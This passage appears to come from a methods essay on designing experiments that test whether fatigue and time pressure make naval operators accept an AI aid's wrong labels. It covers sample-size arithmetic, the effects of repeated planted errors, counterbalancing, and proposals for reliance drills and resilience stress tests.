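Suppose rested operators accept 44% of the aid's wrong labels and tired operators accept 60%. The tired operators may be relying on the aid more, or they may be checking as many labels as the rested operators but misreading more of the evidence. A trial can distinguish these explanations only if it also measures how the operators perform without the aid.

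| | Rested | Tired, if they check less | Tired, if they judge worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse rate | 44% | 60% | 60% |
| Errors on the same aircraft when alone | 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Estimated share of labels accepted unread | 30% | 50% | 30% |

The last row comes from rearranging the earlier model of an operator who accepts some recommendations unread and judges the rest alone. If *m* is the misuse rate and *e* is the error rate on the same aircraft without the aid, then:

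- share accepted unread = (*m* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

This estimate is rough because it assumes that a wrong label does not influence operators who look at the evidence. If tired operators check the evidence less, the navy could redesign the display so that they see the radar track before the label. If they judge the evidence worse, a better display may not help much, and the navy may have to shorten the watch.

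Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, found a similar problem when reanalysing an experiment in which 258 people planned trips with an AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct final answers ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. The share of correct answers before people saw the advice varied almost as much. Harder versions seemed to make people more vulnerable to bad advice, but the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant once Liu allowed for these initial differences.

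Testing tired operators without the aid shows whether the aid protects against the effects of fatigue. If tired and rested operators do equally well with the aid, it may have made up for lost sleep, or the operators may not have needed help. The Navy's sonar experiment could not separate these possibilities because no tired operators searched without the aid.

### How many operators does it take?

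The simplest version of the trial would give each operator one planted error, as the Berlin sleep experiment did. Suppose rested operators accept it 44% of the time and tired operators 20%. The number of people needed in each group is:

- *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, known as 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.4064 ÷ 0.0576, or 55.3, so each group needs 56 people.

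The Berlin groups had 16 people each. By the same approximation, an experiment of that size has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 44% to 20%. The difference between seven acceptances in one Berlin group and one in the other was statistically significant (*p* of about 0.04 on Fisher's exact test), but it is compatible with a true gap between about 7 and 61 percentage points. With 16 people per group, the observed gap must reach 31 points to be significant on that test, so an experiment this small would exaggerate a true gap of 24 points whenever it detected one.

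The calculation also depends heavily on how often rested people accept the error. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in earlier experiments with a similar simulator. If rested operators accepted only 20% of errors and tired operators 9%, a similar proportional fall, each group would need 157 people. Testers should therefore measure the rested rate in a pilot. They also need a rested group in the trial itself, because the rate from an earlier experiment could differ from the rate in the trial by more than the effect being tested.

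Giving each person several planted errors reduces the number of people required, but not in proportion to the number of errors. Somebody who accepts one wrong label is more likely to accept the next, so eight responses from one person provide less information than one response from each of eight people. The design effect measures this loss. If the correlation between a person's responses is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3, or 3.1, and eight responses provide as much information as about 2.6 independent ones.

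| Planted errors per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 4 | 27 |
| 8 | 22 |
| 20 | 19 |

Most of the reduction in group size comes from the first few errors per person. Even with an unlimited number of errors, each group would need 17 people. The correlation of 0.3 is also a guess. If it were 0.6, a trial with eight errors per person would need 36 people per group instead of 22.

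Twenty-two people per group is enough to compare rested and tired operators under one deadline, but the navy also wants to know whether haste changes the effect of tiredness. In the earlier illustration of combined stressors, tiredness lowered the misuse rate from 44% to 28% when operators had time and raised it from 68% to 79% when they did not. These effects differ by 27 points. An estimate of that difference combines the uncertainty in all four groups, so detecting it takes 90 people per group if each person is tested on one planted error, or 35 if each is tested on eight. The invented trial uses 36 so that each group divides evenly among four orders of testing. If the difference were half as large, the trial would need roughly four times as many people.

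Testers can also lose statistical power by analysing only part of their sample. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* reports that its main comparison needed 158 people, according to a calculation made beforehand, and had 157. A narrower analysis of the conditions with AI needed 128 but had only 109, which cut its power to about 73%.

### What repeated planted errors cost

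Operators will probably respond differently to the eighth error than to the first, although the table above assumes they respond the same way. Manzey and colleagues had 88 students supervise a life-support system with an aid that gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before accepted that diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

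Students who had seen an early failure slowly regained trust in the aid over the following blocks of correct advice. Yet they still opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had not seen it fail. Spacing planted errors far apart may therefore allow trust to recover while the errors still affect how operators use the aid.

Wariness after a first error can cancel the advantage of testing each operator on several errors. Suppose rested operators accept 44% of first errors and 10% of later ones, while tired operators accept 20% and 5%. Over eight errors, the averages are about 14% and 7%. To detect such a small gap, testers would need more than 100 people per group, almost twice as many as if each person saw only one error.

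How much operators learn depends partly on feedback. In the life-support simulator, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students could discover that the aid had been wrong. In the invented trial, operators who accept a wrong label are not told until the end, so only those who catch an error have a reason to become warier. Testers should still report the misuse rate separately for the first error, the second and so on, and vary which aircraft the aid mislabels first.

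The right number of errors to plant also depends on the aid. The invented aid mislabels a fifth of difficult contacts, so its real users would soon learn to be wary, and eight errors in 40 reproduce their situation fairly well. With an aid that errs once in several hundred recommendations, the danger is the first error after a long reliable run. Testers should then plant only one error per person, which requires a larger trial.

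Catching an error may also make operators reject good advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants revised their probability estimates after seeing an AI's recommendations. When the AI had just contradicted something they were almost sure of and they had barely changed their estimate, they revised their next one in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. The paper treats this as only suggestive, because most of these cases came from people who seldom revised anything. It is still a good reason to also track the disuse rate after each planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of AI use in general should measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct work alone.

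### Practice, order and manipulation checks

Practice confounded the results of the sonar experiment because everyone was most experienced when they were most tired. Randomly assigning operators to separate tired and rested groups removes this problem, since both groups will have had the same amount of practice. Before the sleepless night, operators should still train until their scores stop improving, or the trial will partly measure how well tired people learn. They should learn the job without the aid first.

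Counterbalancing means varying the order of the conditions so that neither always comes first or last. Within each group of 36, nine operators take each of four orders, starting either with the aid or without it, and with either the first or the second set of aircraft. This spreads the effects of practice and growing tiredness evenly over both conditions. To check whether the aid has lasting effects, such as operators getting out of the habit of searching for evidence, testers can compare only the first blocks, before anyone has switched.

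Testers should also hide when the trial will end. To keep students from guessing when the critical failure would happen, Manzey and colleagues told them all to expect five half-hour blocks, although some stopped after one.

The trial needs manipulation checks for both stressors. A reaction-time test and a sleepiness rating before each block would show whether the sleepless groups were impaired. To check the deadline, testers could compare the eight-second limit with the time operators take in an untimed pilot, and ask operators after each block how rushed they felt.

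A finding of no difference means little if the checks fail for a whole group. If they fail for only a few people, the testers should keep those people in the main analysis. Dropping sleepless operators who stayed alert would leave only those who were badly affected, so the comparison with the rested group would no longer be randomized.

Records of which evidence operators opened can be misleading too. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation after the last decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Tired operators might well be more likely to open readings without taking them in, and a click log would not show the difference. Asking operators what they saw would give away the purpose of the trial, so testers should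 do so only after the final planted error.

### Increasing the strain in steps

A trial that tests only one short deadline and one sleepless night cannot show whether operators' reliance on the aid worsens gradually or suddenly. An aid might work well with 30, 20 and 15 seconds per aircraft and fail at 10. The navy could begin with rested operators and generous deadlines, then shorten the deadlines, then test after an ordinary night watch, and finally after 24 hours awake. The results of each step would also help the navy decide whether the next is worth the discomfort, while stopping rules would still protect each participant.

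Testers should use new operators at each step. If the same people went through every step, they would gain practice as the strain increased, and that practice could hide the effects of the strain. Each step also needs its own rested group for comparison, because operators recruited in March may differ from those recruited in October.

### Deciding on the analysis beforehand

Testers must set the scoring rules before they collect data, because the way they count missed deadlines can change the result. Suppose a hurried operator accepts four of the eight planted errors, rejects two and runs out of time on two. The misuse rate is 67% if testers ignore the missed deadlines, 50% if they count them as rejections and 75% if they count them as acceptances. Smith and colleagues divided the number of wrong cues the operator accepted by the number the operator had seen. That is sensible for a search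 with plenty of time, but it doesn't settle how to count an aircraft that an operator saw but did not respond to within eight seconds.

The best main rule for missed deadlines is probably to copy what the real system does when nobody responds. If that system keeps the aid's label, missing a deadline has the same result as accepting the label.

Testers should also choose one main comparison. They could compare tired and rested operators in eight ways, because there are two measures (misuse and disuse), two deadlines, and a choice between analysing the first error or all eight errors. If lost sleep had no effect and the eight tests were independent, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. A dated public plan that states the main comparison, the exclusions and the timeout rule prevents testers from choosing whichever result looks best.

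The choice of measure can also determine a trial's result in advance. *Offloading Score* judged its measure valid if it rose under time pressure. That may be reasonable for comparing programmers, but a trial that asks whether time pressure increases reliance cannot use a measure that was accepted because it rises under time pressure.

The plan should state the largest difference the navy could safely ignore. With 36 people per group and eight aid errors per person, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups is about 14 percentage points. Even if the trial found no difference, tired operators might still accept up to 14 points more of the aid's errors than rested ones. If the navy regards a ten-point rise as dangerous, it would need a larger trial before calling the aid safe for tired crews.

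### Reliance drills and the 2026 stress test

Two recent proposals focus on the aid's errors. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) suggest that organisations secretly insert mistakes into the AI advice their staff receive, much as companies send fake phishing emails. Staff who report the mistake pass, and those who accept it get feedback or training. In one example, doctors use an AI to draft emails, one in every thousand drafts contains a planted error, and the system stops the doctors from sending it. For military command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment, in long sessions that imitate a real watch.

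Training drills could include planted errors rare enough to surprise people, which a two-hour trial cannot. If 100 operators each stood 60 training watches a year with 50 recommendations per watch, planting an error in one recommendation per thousand would produce 300 errors a year. The navy could then compare tired and rested watches, although it would not have assigned operators to them at random. Drills that give feedback also change operators' behaviour, so later results would describe crews trained by earlier drills.

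Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. This is narrower than the misuse rate, which also includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. Their proposed test of the drills therefore includes a group without AI. About 150 medical students would answer questions alone, with AI, or with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback.

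Researchers have not agreed on how to define over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, and another ten looked at whether people gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so even with a consistent measure, the results might not apply to trained operators.

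Liu's paper proposes a "Resilience Stress Test" in which the stressor is an unreliable AI, not fatigue or fear. Testers first measure how well people perform, then make the AI worse in a way specified beforehand, and track how far performance falls and whether it recovers. They also measure performance when the AI is right, because people can do well with the worsened AI by ignoring it. In an experiment on judging art, participants who held up best against wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

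Liu tested the method on data from five earlier experiments with 1,074 people. In one, 100 people chose chess moves with an AI's help, and for some of them the quality of the AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 moves. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five moves and recovered only to 33% over the following five. The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the harm came from the advice.

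An aid could pass this test with rested users and still fail with a tired crew. Testers could check for this by combining the test with the invented trial. After 40 aircraft, the aid's accuracy could fall from 80% to 40%, as if an enemy had begun jamming one of its sensors. The testers would then compare how many wrong labels rested and tired operators accepted before they adjusted. This would test whether sleep-deprived people can revise a habit that has stopped working, a question the sleep-loss experiments left out.
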